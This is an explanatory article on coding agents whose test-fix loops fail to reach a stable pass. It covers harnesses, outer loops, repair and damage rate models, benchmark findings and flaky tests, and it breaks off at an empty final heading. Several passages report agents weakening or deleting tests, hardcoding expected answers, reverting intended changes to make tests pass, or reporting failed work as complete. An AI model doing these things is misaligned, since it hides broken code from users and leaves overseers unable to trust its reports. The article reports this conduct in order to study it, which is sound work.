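# Coding agents that keep fixing failing tests without reaching a stable pass

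## What is a test-fix loop, and when has it failed to converge?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by using tools to read files, edit them and run commands until the work seems finished or something stops it. Much of this work is a test-fix loop, in which the agent changes the code, runs the project's tests, reads which ones fail, and changes the code again. Many of these loops end in working software, but in others the agent keeps fixing failures without reaching a state where all the tests pass and keep passing.

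Engineers say that a loop converges when it reaches a stable pass. The word comes from mathematics, where a sequence converges if it settles towards a value. Deciding whether a loop has failed to converge takes more care, because a run can stop short of a stable pass for very different reasons, and a log that ends in "tests failing" is consistent with most of them.

### The agent, its harness and one round

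The harness is the program around the model. It supplies the tools, feeds their results back to the model and ends the run. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, the smallest roughly 100 lines long, and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; tools; some management of what the model gets to read; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works even if the model disobeys its instructions. An agent harness acts while the work is still going on, unlike test harnesses and evaluation harnesses, which run tests or grade finished work.

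Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers count and bill usage in tokens. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so the prompt grows with every step. The text the model can read at a given moment is its context, which must fit into a window of limited size. When the conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may lose details of an early failed repair.

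A test suite is a project's collection of automated tests, each of which runs part of the program and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose an agent has to add sales tax to a program that prints shop receipts, and tests for the feature already exist. The agent runs the suite, and the output lists the failing tests with their expected and actual values. The model reads this, opens the files that look relevant and requests an edit. The harness writes the edit to disk. The agent then runs the suite again and gets a new list. One change followed by one test run is a round.

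A round can take many model calls, so the limits that different harnesses set aren't always directly comparable. Barbaste and colleagues report that, by default, the harness Hermes allows 90 iterations of its loop and the harness Aider allows three "reflections". Hermes counts model steps, whereas Aider counts the times it sends errors or failing tests back to the model, which is much closer to counting rounds.

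### The loop inside the agent and the loop outside it

In Codex and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the loop just described ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message, whether or not the tests pass. Some harnesses add a check at this point. Hermes, for example, sends the model back to work if it has changed code and has produced no fresh evidence that the change works.

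Many developers now put a further loop around the agent. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a machine that takes a task from a queue, attempts it and stops. A harness then determines whether the work is finished. If it isn't, the harness continues the session, adds a message, starts a new session or hands the task to another machine. This outer loop acts after the agent has stopped, while the inner loop runs within a single session.

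The best-known outer loop goes by the name of Ralph Wiggum. Geoffrey Huntley created it, and it went viral in the last weeks of 2025, according to Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*. Osmani (2026), in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, gives the steps:

1. A script picks an unfinished task from a list and starts the agent on it.
2. The agent writes the code, and the tests and other checks run.
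3. If the checks pass, the change goes into the project's version history.
4. The list and a log of lessons get an update.
5. The script starts a new agent with an empty context, and the steps repeat until no task is left or a limit ends the run.

The new agent has no memory of earlier sessions, so it knows about a failed repair only if a file records it. If the log is poor, an outer loop can keep repeating failed repairs even though each session, taken alone, looks like a sensible first attempt. *Ralph loop* (2026), a short entry on the technique by the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an "expectation that the codebase will converge toward the spec", but nothing in the steps guarantees convergence.

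Claude Code also has an outer loop built in. The user types a condition, for example that all tests in a certain folder pass, and after each turn a second, smaller model classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that this second model runs no commands and judges only what the conversation contains, including test output the working agent has produced there. Anthropic therefore advises users to write into the condition whatever must not change, such as the other test files. Users can also set a maximum number of turns. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) lists reaching the goal and reaching the maximum as the two ways such a loop can stop, so a loop can stop without converging.

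### Code, tests and environment

A test result depends on the code, the tests and the environment, any of which can change during a run. The environment includes the installed packages, the network, memory and processor time. A loop has converged when every required test passes and still passes on a rerun with no edits in between. The required tests are the ones the task specified, in their original form. An agent's changes to a test or the environment count as part of the solution only if the task calls for them.

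SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports on GitHub, offers a usable rule for the code. As Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tests that failed at the start must now pass, and tests that passed at the start must still pass. The second requirement guards against regressions, which are tests that a change breaks.

An agent that can edit files can usually edit the tests too, so the tests need to be monitored for changes. Even if the agent leaves them alone, convergence shows only that the code passes the tests that ran. Benchmarks often judge the final code with held-out tests, which the agent cannot see. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that build on their own earlier code, found that agents typically stop once the public tests or their own tests pass. In 52% of the steps that failed, the agent reported the step as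 complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. Many of these loops may well have converged on the tests the agent could see even though the code was wrong.

Changes in the environment can turn a pass into a failure without any edit to the code. When Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 archived evaluations, rebuilding the software images in which the tests run changed the majority verdict in only 16 of them (0.83%). The effect grows over months. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and found 12 in which packages, web services or web pages had changed since release. Within a single run, an outage is more likely to be the problem. Osmani mentions that when an external service is down, the tests fail whatever the agent does, so the resulting loop is little evidence of how well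 the agent can repair code.

### Five outcomes

The good outcome is a stable pass, as defined above. Four others are easy to confuse with one another, or with it.

In a stall, the set of failing tests stays essentially the same from round to round. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes the typical signs: the model reruns a command that has already failed, keeps getting the same error message, or rereads files without editing anything. According to *Agent Stuck Detector*, the OpenHands harness flags an agent when the same action has produced the same result four times, or an error three times. Such rules catch repeated actions, but they can miss a stall in which an agent rewrites a function in five different ways and the same test fails each time.

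A cycle occurs when the agent returns to an earlier state of the code or an earlier set of failing tests. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) describes one in cloud configuration files, where the model appeared to move between versions that passed different subsets of the security checks. Each round of a cycle fixes something, so it looks like a success when viewed alone.

False convergence looks like a stable pass, but the visible tests all pass only because the agent has weakened or deleted tests, or has written code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a loop in which a test that required the value 5 ended up accepting almost any value other than zero.

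In the remaining outcome, a budget cap (a preset limit on rounds, tokens, money or time) stops a run that is progressing slowly. Most repair tools have a cap, and *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) calls the usual choice of limit arbitrary. A run that was still progressing when it hit the cap might have converged later. Statisticians call such a run censored, because it needed more rounds than it got and nobody knows how many. *SpecPath* (2026), which gave its agents 20 minutes per task, acknowledges that a timeout can cause nearly complete work to be recorded as a failure.

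How much this matters depends on the set-up. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts they examined on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time. When they raised the time limit, by up to 32 times, agents solved more tasks, and a gap of about 20 percentage points between two harnesses running the same model closed. So a good part of what had looked like inability was slowness. But other tasks stayed unsolved even at the largest budget, where most agents rarely ran out of time. In *Multi-step SWE*, by contrast, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, since most agents had stopped long before. The study concludes that its runs cannot show whether a larger budget would have helped. These runs are also censored, although the agents ended them before reaching any cap.

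A finite run can prove that a test-fix loop converged, but not that convergence was impossible. A failed run shows only that the loop did not reach a stable pass within a given number of rounds and a given budget.

### An invented trace of six rounds

This invented example returns to the receipt program, which initially ignores discounts and prints no tax. There are three tests. The test *discount* checks that a member's discount comes off the price. The other two use an order of three items at 93 cents each, with a 5% tax. The test *total* checks that the tax on the whole order is 14 cents, which is 5% of $2.79 (13.95 cents) rounded to the nearest cent. The test *items* checks that the taxes printed beside the items add up to the tax printed at the bottom.

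| Round | What the agent changes | Failing tests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | *discount*, *items*, *total* |
| 1 | Subtracts the discount | *items*, *total* |
| 2 | Adds tax, rounded for each item | *total* |
| 3 | Rounds the bottom figure from the tax on the whole order | *items* |
| 4 | Goes back to adding up the rounded item taxes | *total* |
| 5 | Rounds from the whole order again, in a new function | *items* |
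| 6 | Adds up the rounded item taxes again | *total* |

The tax on one item is 4.65 cents, which rounds to 5. The version from round 2 adds three of these rounded amounts, prints 15 cents at the bottom and fails *total*. The version from round 3 prints the correct 14 cents at the bottom, but it still prints 5 cents beside each of the three items and fails *items*. Both tests can pass at once, because a receipt that shows 5, 5 and 4 cents beside the items and 14 at the bottom satisfies both.

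Up to round 2, the loop looks about to converge. Round 3 is ambiguous because *items*, which passed in round 2, now fails, but *total* passes for the first time. Many successful repairs go through a similar stage. An observer could not tell the cycle from progress until round 4, when the same tests fail as after round 2.

An observer can notice the repetition only by keeping the earlier sets of failing tests. Someone who only counts failures sees 3, 2, 1 and then 1 for the rest of the run, and would take it for a stall. Someone who checks only whether the failures change would do worse and take it for progress, since they change in every round. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for limiting what agents spend, has a model judge whether an agent is stuck, and the model's instructions list "changing failures" among the signs of real progress. The OpenHands rule for alternating patterns requires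 six or more alternations, so it would probably not fire within these six rounds either.

The agent could still reach a pass after round 4, perhaps in round 7, because a successful fix is possible in every round and a model's output varies between attempts. The repeated set of failures is not very strong evidence by itself that the agent is stuck. Three tests allow only seven different sets of failures, so any run that never passes must repeat one by its seventh round, even if the agent is learning something each time. With *n* tests there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, so in a suite of several hundred tests, a return to exactly the same twenty failures is hard to attribute to chance. When only one or two tests are still failing, a repeat is again weaker evidence, and the observer should compare the code as well.

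## Why can fixing one failure bring back another?

The agent kept cycling on the receipt program because two tests depended on the same few lines, and each edit that made one test pass made the other fail. Larger programs have much more shared code like this. For example, invoices, reminders and a tax report may all use the same function to calculate due dates. An agent that has just read an error message about invoices has little reason to check the other two, so its edit can fix the invoices and break the reminders or the tax report. Whether the agent reaches a stable pass depends largely on how often its edits fix failures and how often they cause new ones.

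### Repair rate and damage rate

*Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) and *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) describe repair loops with the same two probabilities. The repair rate, α, is the probability that a round corrects an incorrect program, and the damage rate, β, is the probability that a round breaks a correct one. A program counts as correct if it passes every test the researchers use to judge it, including held-out tests.

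Suppose a program is correct with probability *q* before a round. It can be correct afterwards in two ways. Either it was correct already and the round did no damage, which has probability *q*(1 − β), or it was incorrect and the round repaired it, which has probability (1 − *q*)α. Adding the two gives the probability after the round:

*q*′ = *q*(1 − β) + (1 − *q*)α

The probability stops changing when repairs and damage balance, that is, when (1 − *q*)α = *q*β. Solving for *q* gives the fixed point α/(α + β).

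With a repair rate of 0.3 and a damage rate of 0.1, the fixed point is 0.75. A program that starts out incorrect is correct with probability 0.30 after one round, 0.48 after two and 0.59 after three, gradually approaching 0.75. If the program is already correct with probability 0.90, a forced round (one that the harness demands whether or not the program is correct) lowers that to 0.84, and a second lowers it to 0.80. So whether another round by the same agent helps depends on how likely the program is to be correct already. According to Gao and colleagues, another round does harm on average once *q* exceeds α/(α + β), and a stopping rule can use the same threshold.

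A loop of forced rounds never reaches a stable pass. With these numbers, 97% of runs produce a correct program at least once within ten rounds, but only about 75% have one at the end of the tenth.

If the harness instead stops at the first full pass and keeps that code, the damage rate no longer matters, because no round follows a pass. The probability of finishing within *t* rounds is 1 − (1 − α)^*t*, which approaches 1 as *t* grows for any repair rate α above zero. The average run takes 1/α rounds, which is a little over three here.

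All this assumes that the check accepts every correct program and rejects every incorrect one. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of the incorrect programs it sees, about one run in ten ends with an incorrect program. A larger budget doesn't help these runs, because they stop once the check accepts a program. If the check wrongly rejects a correct program, the harness makes the agent do another round of changes, which can break the program.

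The model also assumes that α and β are the same for every round and every bug. Real bugs differ in difficulty, and a bug that has survived ten rounds is probably one of the hard ones, so the model's prediction of eventual success is too optimistic.

### A suite of many tests

With only two states, a program that fails one test looks the same as a program that fails fifty. A slightly richer model counts the failing tests. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. A suite has *n* tests. In each round the agent fixes one failing test with probability *r*, and it breaks each passing test with a small probability *d*. If *F* tests are failing, a round fixes *r* tests on average and breaks *d*(*n* − *F*). These balance when

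*F* = *n* − *r*/*d*

Suppose there are 100 tests, and in each round the agent has an 80% chance of fixing one failing test and a 1% chance of breaking any given passing test. Fixes and breakages then balance at 100 − 0.8/0.01 = 20 failing tests. When 60 tests are failing, a round fixes 0.8 tests on average and breaks 0.4. When only 5 are failing, it still fixes 0.8 but breaks 0.95, because more passing tests are exposed to the same 1% risk. The run would therefore make rapid early progress and then stall near 20 failures.

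If the chance of breaking a test is halved to 0.5%, the formula gives a negative number, −60. The agent then fixes tests faster than it breaks them, however many are failing, and the count drifts down to zero. Starting from 20 failing tests, this takes about 60 rounds. The loop stalls when *d* is above *r*/*n*, which is 0.8% in this example, so a fairly small difference in how often the agent breaks tests can determine whether it finishes. This threshold falls as the suite grows. With 200 tests and nothing else changed, the agent with the 0.5% chance also stalls, at around 40 failures.

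By the same arithmetic, an agent with a low chance of breaking any single test can have a high damage rate for the whole program. If all 100 tests pass and the harness forces another round, the more careful agent leaves them all intact with probability 0.995^100, or 61%, so its damage rate is 39%.

A loop that stalls near 20 failures can still finish. The count fluctuates, typically by about seven tests either way, and a long enough run of luck would take it to zero. By a rough calculation, this would take several thousand rounds on average. If the suite were ten times as large and each test were one tenth as likely to break, the count would settle around 200 failures and the average wait would exceed a billion billion rounds, so in practice the loop would never finish.

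A loop that can never finish has a different kind of cause. Perhaps no program passes all the tests, the agent never proposes the edit that the bug requires, or the process is fully deterministic and has entered a cycle.

The weakest assumption here is that tests break independently. In practice, one bad edit to a shared function may break thirty tests at once, while most rounds break none. The balance formula still holds because it uses only averages, but it is a less reliable guide to any single run. A run may well reach zero failing tests in the rounds between two such edits.

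### Repair without test results

Wang-Lin and colleagues measured both rates for models that reviewed the same program repeatedly. They took 20 competitive-programming problems and 40 C++ submissions to each, some correct and some not, typically about 40 lines long. In each round they gave the model the current program and an instruction to fix bugs if there were any. They gave it no test results, record of earlier changes or description of the problem. They checked whether each version was correct using held-out tests, 23 per problem on average. The two models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which are both small and far weaker than the models that coding agents use today.

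The researchers compared two ways of editing. In one, the model wrote out the whole corrected file. In the other, it named the single most important bug and replaced one passage of code. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely token.

At temperature zero, in runs that began with a correct program, damage was far more common than repair. Gemini had a repair rate of 6% and a damage rate of 29% with small edits, against 4% and 17% with whole-file edits. Qwen's rates were 4% and 42% with small edits, and 2% and 10% with whole-file edits. At temperature 0.7, the whole-file damage rates fell to about 1.5%, but the repair rates also fell, to below 1%. Repair was more common than damage in one configuration, where Gemini started from incorrect programs and rewrote whole files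 at temperature zero. It repaired 10% and damaged 7%. The rates therefore depend on which programs enter the loop, and a model with a fixed α and β leaves this out.

Many runs ended in cycles. At temperature zero, a model without memory of earlier rounds always makes the same change to the same program, so once any version recurs, the run repeats the same edits forever. A finite run otherwise cannot prove that convergence is impossible, but a recurring version does prove it as long as the model service is deterministic. Wang-Lin and colleagues checked that the service was deterministic during their runs, but could not guarantee identical results later. In one cycle of length two, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation and put it back in the next round, justifying each change in writing. Other cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so the outcome depended on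 which round was last.

Small edits produced markedly more cycles than whole-file edits, and the cycles were longer. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, whereas a small edit often requires a compensating edit elsewhere. The comparison doesn't isolate edit size, though, because only the small-edit prompt limited the model to fixing one bug per round.

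We can infer little about ordinary test-fix loops from the high damage rates in this experiment, because those loops give the model test results and can stop when the tests pass. The rates are more relevant to a harness that prompts the model for "one more review" of working code without external evidence that the code already works.

### Test results from an earlier version

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the model broke correct programs even though it received test results. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to revise each of 30 short, buggy Python functions three times. The researchers varied the information it received between revisions and ran every condition five times per task. In one condition, the model received a current trace, which reports how many tests the current version passes and describes up to three failures.

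With current traces, the share of correct programs was 0.820 after the first revision, 0.673 after the second and 0.693 after the third. The share that had been correct at any point so far rose from 0.820 to 0.847 and then to 0.853, so a study that reported only the best version so far would have shown steady improvement. Other conditions showed no such drop. When the model learned only whether the tests had passed, the share of correct programs after each revision was 0.700, 0.700 and 0.720, so extra rounds were not harmful in general.

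These figures allow a small test of the two-state model. In the 150 runs with current traces, the second revision repaired 4 of the 27 incorrect programs and damaged 26 of the 123 correct ones, so α was about 0.15 and β about 0.21. If both rates had stayed constant, the share of correct programs would have fallen to 0.58 after the third revision, but it rose to 0.69. The equation is sound for describing what happened in one round, but it predicts the next round poorly if the rates come from a single earlier one.

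A second experiment examined one cause of damage more closely. For 27 of the tasks, the researchers froze one incorrect and one correct version of the function, then gave the model different reports about the same code. They paired some of the correct versions with a stale trace, a failure report from the incorrect version that the prompt presented as current. In one task, the function shifted each letter of a text by a fixed number of places, 12 in the incorrect version and 4 in the correct one. When the model saw the stale trace, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs. The trace's inputs and expected outputs were accurate, but the failures came from the incorrect version, not the code the model was given.

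The larger Qwen2.5-14B model was more susceptible overall. It damaged 34 of 135 correct starts after a stale trace and 4 of 135 after a current one, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 37). Neutral text of the same length led to damage in 17 of 135, so some of the harm seems to come from receiving any long report. The remaining gap between stale and neutral text was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the 7B model the counts were 12 and 5, and that difference was not significant either.

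In each of those 5 cases, the model replied that it was done and included no code, and the experiment's software treated the reply as a failed patch. A harness that kept the current version when the model said it was done would have avoided all five. So the harness can cause part of what looks like a model's damage rate. It can also leave stale reports in the context. In a long session, test output from earlier rounds usually remains there, and unless each report is labeled with the version it describes, the model has to work out which reports still apply.

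Gao and colleagues then tried a guard that ties each report to a version of the code, accepts a patch only if it passes an extra set of tests, and otherwise restores the last good version. In 540 new runs, the number of correct starting programs that were damaged fell from 13 of 135 to none, but the number of incorrect ones that were repaired also fell, from 100 of 135 to 93. Runs that ended with an accepted and correct program fell from 219 of 270 to 211, and the guard missed the success criterion the researchers had set in advance.

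They also tested guards of this kind on 24 historical bugs from nine Python projects, using four different models. None of the effects was statistically significant after correction. This is weak evidence against the guards, because nearly all the runs used up their allowed actions before reaching an accepted completion. Only 4 to 12 of each model's 288 runs reached one, so even a useful guard's effect would have been hard to detect.

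### Checks that switch back and forth

*Looping Is Not Reliability* studied single functions. *Does Fixing Break Security?* used a much larger sample of 5,968 runs and studied configuration files that describe a company's cloud servers, networks and access rights. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, wrote these files and then had up to five rounds to repair them, using a security scanner's list of failed checks.

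It counts 2,639 regressions, each a security check that passed before a round and failed after it. Of these, 36.6% passed again later in the same run, mostly in the next round. Rounds with regressions had larger edits, averaging 140 changed lines compared with 54 in other rounds. In 79% of the rounds with regressions, the model had added, removed or renamed whole components of the configuration, and the rewritten version tended to lose security settings.

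However, most of these regressions may not be real. A single check can apply to several components, and the scanner lists it as both passed and failed if one component complies and another does not. Under a strict rule that counts only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, 282 regressions remain, and the share of runs with at least one drops from 13.8% to 3.3%. But the strict rule can miss real damage, such as when one of two storage areas loses its encryption.

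The study also reports that 28.5% of runs contained a check that flipped back and forth, from pass to fail to pass or the reverse. Three checks on access permissions flipped most often, each in more than 800 runs. The 28.5% is hard to reconcile with the 13.8% of runs that had regressions. Any check that flips back and forth must at some point go from pass to fail, so fewer runs should have flipping checks than regressions. The mismatch may be because the regression count compares only neighbouring rounds in which the scanner could read the file, whereas a flip can span rounds in which it could not. Permission checks are also the group that shrinks most under the strict rule, so the true frequency of cycles is probably well below 28.5%.

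### How often current agents break working code

Regressions get less attention than they deserve. *TDAD* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing them, points out that SWE-bench tests for regressions but leaves the results out of its leaderboards. Some newer benchmarks report how often regressions occur.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), four agents tried to repair bugs that require changes in several separate places. Two of the agents left an average of 1.5 and 2.1 more failing tests than they had found. In the many-test model, these agents were below their balance point, where a change breaks more tests than it fixes.

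*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested seven agents on 199 tasks, nearly all new features, in a software framework for numerical computing. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least one existing test in 27% of the tasks, and the same agent with the newer Opus 4.7 did so in 16%. An agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in about 45%. The framework is a compiler in which most operations pass through the same few stages, so a small mistake in one stage can break many tests.

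*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a long test-fix loop. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent changes the code, and the tests run again, for up to 20 rounds. The benchmark has 100 tasks, each covering on average 233 days of a real project's history. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. Regressions became more frequent in later iterations for 12 of the 20 models. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models resort to trial and error once the easy requirements are done. That explanation is plausible, but 12 out of 20 is close to what chance alone would produce.

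*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It tested ten current agents on 280 chains of 20 change requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. For each request, the agent starts a new conversation with the code left by the previous request. Held-out tests then check this request and all earlier ones, but the agent never sees the results. Agents broke a previously passing test while working on a later request in 23% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was damage to behaviour that the request had not touched.

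In one of their cases, a sensible repair broke a change that an earlier request had asked for. That request, in the project lkml, changed an output format so that a name no longer had a colon after it, but the project's own visible tests still required the colon. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5 was asked to add an unrelated function. It ran the visible tests, found two failures, and established that they predated its work, but fixed them anyway by restoring the colon. All 87 visible tests then passed and the agent reported success, but two held-out tests for the new format now failed. They passed again three requests later. The outdated tests had much the same effect as a stale trace, because they described what the program used to do. The other nine models passed this request at their first attempt, and Fable 5 passed it in five attempts out of eight.

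Cuadron and Gupta also ran an experiment that yields both a repair rate and a damage rate for current agents. After each submission, a supervisor could send a message saying that the work had failed verification, without naming a test. Sometimes the message was true, and sometimes it was a deliberate false alarm about correct work, which amounts to a forced round. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier studies. The last column is the fixed point α/(α + β), the share of programs that would be correct in the long run if the rounds never stopped and the rates stayed constant.

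| Source | Model and set-up | Repair rate | Damage rate | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang-Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, small edits, no test results | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| Wang-Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole files, no test results | 4% | 17% | 20% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, current traces | 89% | 3% | 97% |
| Cuadron and Gupta | GPT-5.6, same conversation | 29% | 1.4% | 95% |
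| Cuadron and Gupta | GPT-6 Astra, same conversation | 38% | 1.7% | 96% |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | 17% | 4.5% | 79% |
| Cuadron and Gupta | GPT-6.1 Sol, new conversation | 13% | 4.2% | 75% |

The repair rates are not comparable between studies, because the 14B model was fixing short functions and the current agents were fixing their own mistakes in whole projects. The damage rates are more informative. When GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra received a false alarm in the conversation in which they had done the work, they almost always changed the code, but in about 97% of cases the changes did no harm. When an agent received the same kind of false alarm in a new conversation, damage was about three times as common, and smaller samples put it as high as 11% for one model. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the extra damage to the agent having to rediscover the work before it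 can fix it. Agents in Ralph Wiggum-style outer loops are in a similar position, because every session starts with an empty context.

The fixed points call for caution because an agent's repair rate comes from requests it first got wrong, while its damage rate comes from requests it first got right, which were probably easier. A single program may not move between right and wrong at these rates. A false alarm also gives the agent more reason to edit than a neutral request to look again does.

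### Repair and damage tend to rise together

Making agents more reluctant to edit can protect working code, but it also makes them repair less. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a direction in Qwen's internal activations that corresponds to the belief that code contains a bug. When they pushed the activations away from it, the loop stopped at once. All the correct programs stayed correct, but none of the incorrect ones were fixed. The guard that Gao and colleagues tested had a similar but weaker effect.

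Telling an agent which tests failed seems to improve the balance between repairs and breakages. Cuadron and Gupta compared a message saying only that verification had failed with one that also named the failing tests. For Claude Opus 5.5, naming the tests raised the share of mistakes repaired in one round from 17% to 45%. It also raised the share of rounds that broke another test from 7% to 12%, because the agent changed more code. For GPT-6.1 Sol, repairs rose from 13% to 37% and breakages from 5% to 13%. Both models made more repairs for every breakage when the message named the failing tests.

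Over whole chains, the net effect of repair was positive even with the bare message. One repair round after each failed request raised the share of chains that ended with every test passing by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, and raised the share with at least one regression along the way by 3 to 9 points. Without any message, only 14% to 33% of the failing tests ever passed again. So an agent that gets no message avoids the regressions that extra repair rounds can cause, but most of its existing mistakes stay in the code.

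### People do it too

Software engineers knew about this problem long before coding agents existed. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined bug fixes in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs in released versions were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of processes that run side by side, the figure was 39%. Unfamiliarity with the code was part of the reason, as 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before.

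These percentages don't show whether people or agents are more careful. The human fixes had reached users, often after another developer's review, and an incorrect one may just have left the original bug unfixed. The agents' figures cover single rounds or requests that nobody reviewed.

In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) looked for chains of bugs in which the fix for one caused the next. Of 1,542 changes that fixed regressions in Linux, they found 60 (about 4%) that had also introduced a new regression. This is probably an undercount, because they could recognise such a change only if bug reports or the version history showed the connection. Bugs in these chains made up 8.4% of the regressions in the sample, but took about 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones.

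They attribute much of the trouble to missing tests. Most of the affected code controls hardware, and a developer can rarely try a change on every device it will run on. In one chain, a change meant to work around faulty firmware caused crashes on computers with certain Intel graphics chips. The fix for the crashes got the size of a memory table wrong on an older chip. The next fix got it wrong again, and a third bug report followed. In the earlier reports, the driver's main developer had written of wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The chain took 290 days from the first report to the last fix.

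## What happens when the tests are flaky or brittle?

Most of the failing tests discussed so far were caused by real faults in the code, but tests can also fail when the code is correct. An agent that mistakes such a failure for a real fault will start changing code that doesn't need fixing.

### Flaky tests, brittle tests and environment failures

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang et al., 2025) describes one from Uber. The test did not wait for an update running in the background to finish before checking that it had happened, so the test sometimes failed on a busy machine. Of 197 flaky tests that Uber's developers repaired with the FlakyGuard tool, 37% failed because of the order in which parallel tasks happened to run. Another 33% assumed a fixed order in a collection whose order varies between runs.

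A brittle test fails after a change that leaves the intended behaviour intact, and it usually fails on every rerun. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes one night of work on an app whose test suite had been written by agents. About a dozen sets of changes were waiting to be merged, but the tests relied on brittle prepared data, and 49 automated test runs failed, repeatedly blocking changes for reasons unrelated to their content. Professional benchmarks have related problems. Ding and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken, some because their tests reject correct code.

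An environment failure has a cause outside both the code and the tests. For example, the browser tests in Lee's case study often failed because a web page took more than 60 seconds to open. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 350,246 builds, in which environmental factors such as timeouts, dropped connections and memory errors caused 33% of the broken builds.

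Each of these calls for a different response. A rerun will often clear a flaky failure, but it won't fix a brittle test, and during an outage it helps only once the service is back. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch* (2026) stresses that a failure can be repeatable even when it is unrelated to a developer's change. Running the same test on the code from before the change would expose many of these failures.

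### How a false failure leads to a bad edit

Suppose an agent has just fixed a bug correctly, and an unrelated flaky test fails in the next run. The output looks the same as it would for a real bug, with a test name, an expected value and an actual one. The agent blames its latest edit and revises or removes it. The flaky test then passes, as it almost certainly would have anyway, and the agent concludes that the revision worked. If the revision brought back the original bug, another test may now fail, and the agent has to fix the same bug again.

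At Meta, a repair agent started automatically whenever a test broke, so flaky tests could trigger it. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that the agent proposed 1,589 changes from February to April 2025, of which engineers accepted 405. One reviewer wrote that the cause was "almost certainly a flaky test", not the code pattern the agent had identified. The paper groups such comments with a larger number about tests that somebody had already fixed, so it is unclear how common they were. In response, Meta ran each test once more before starting the agent and moved the agent to a more consistent environment. The extra run usually filters out tests that rarely fail, but a test that fails half the time will still get through half the time.

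Meta's agent also had trouble with outdated tests. When a developer had changed the code on purpose but not the test, the agent sometimes made the test pass by undoing the change. Meta added a check for repairs that closely resembled a reversal of the original change, and began letting the agent edit some tests.

In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) inspected 63 unsuccessful runs of a repair agent at Google. One pattern they describe is the agent abandoning a correct fix after an error from an unrelated or flaky test.

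### Why large suites rarely run clean

A tiny rate of false failures is enough to cause trouble in a large suite. Suppose correct code has 1,000 independent tests, and each fails falsely once in 1,000 runs. The probability that all of them pass is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If each of 1,000 tests fails falsely once in 1,000 runs, correct code gets a clean run only 37% of the time. With *n* tests that each fail falsely with a small probability *p*, the chance of a clean run is about e^(−*np*). At one false failure per 1,000 runs, that chance is 90% with 100 tests and about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000 tests. Convergence also requires a second clean run without edits, which lowers the 37% to 14%. For a 95% chance of one clean run, each of the 1,000 tests could fail falsely only about once in 19,500 runs.

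If the agent edits the code after every failed run, each edit risks breaking a correct program. Claude Opus 5.5 broke correct programs after 4.5% of false alarms in new conversations. At that rate, about 7% of correct programs would break at least once before their first clean run. With 3,000 tests, the share would be 46%.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume that false failures are independent. One slow machine can make dozens of tests fail in the same run. If false failures cluster like this, more runs will have none at the same average failure rate.

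### How often tests fail falsely in industry

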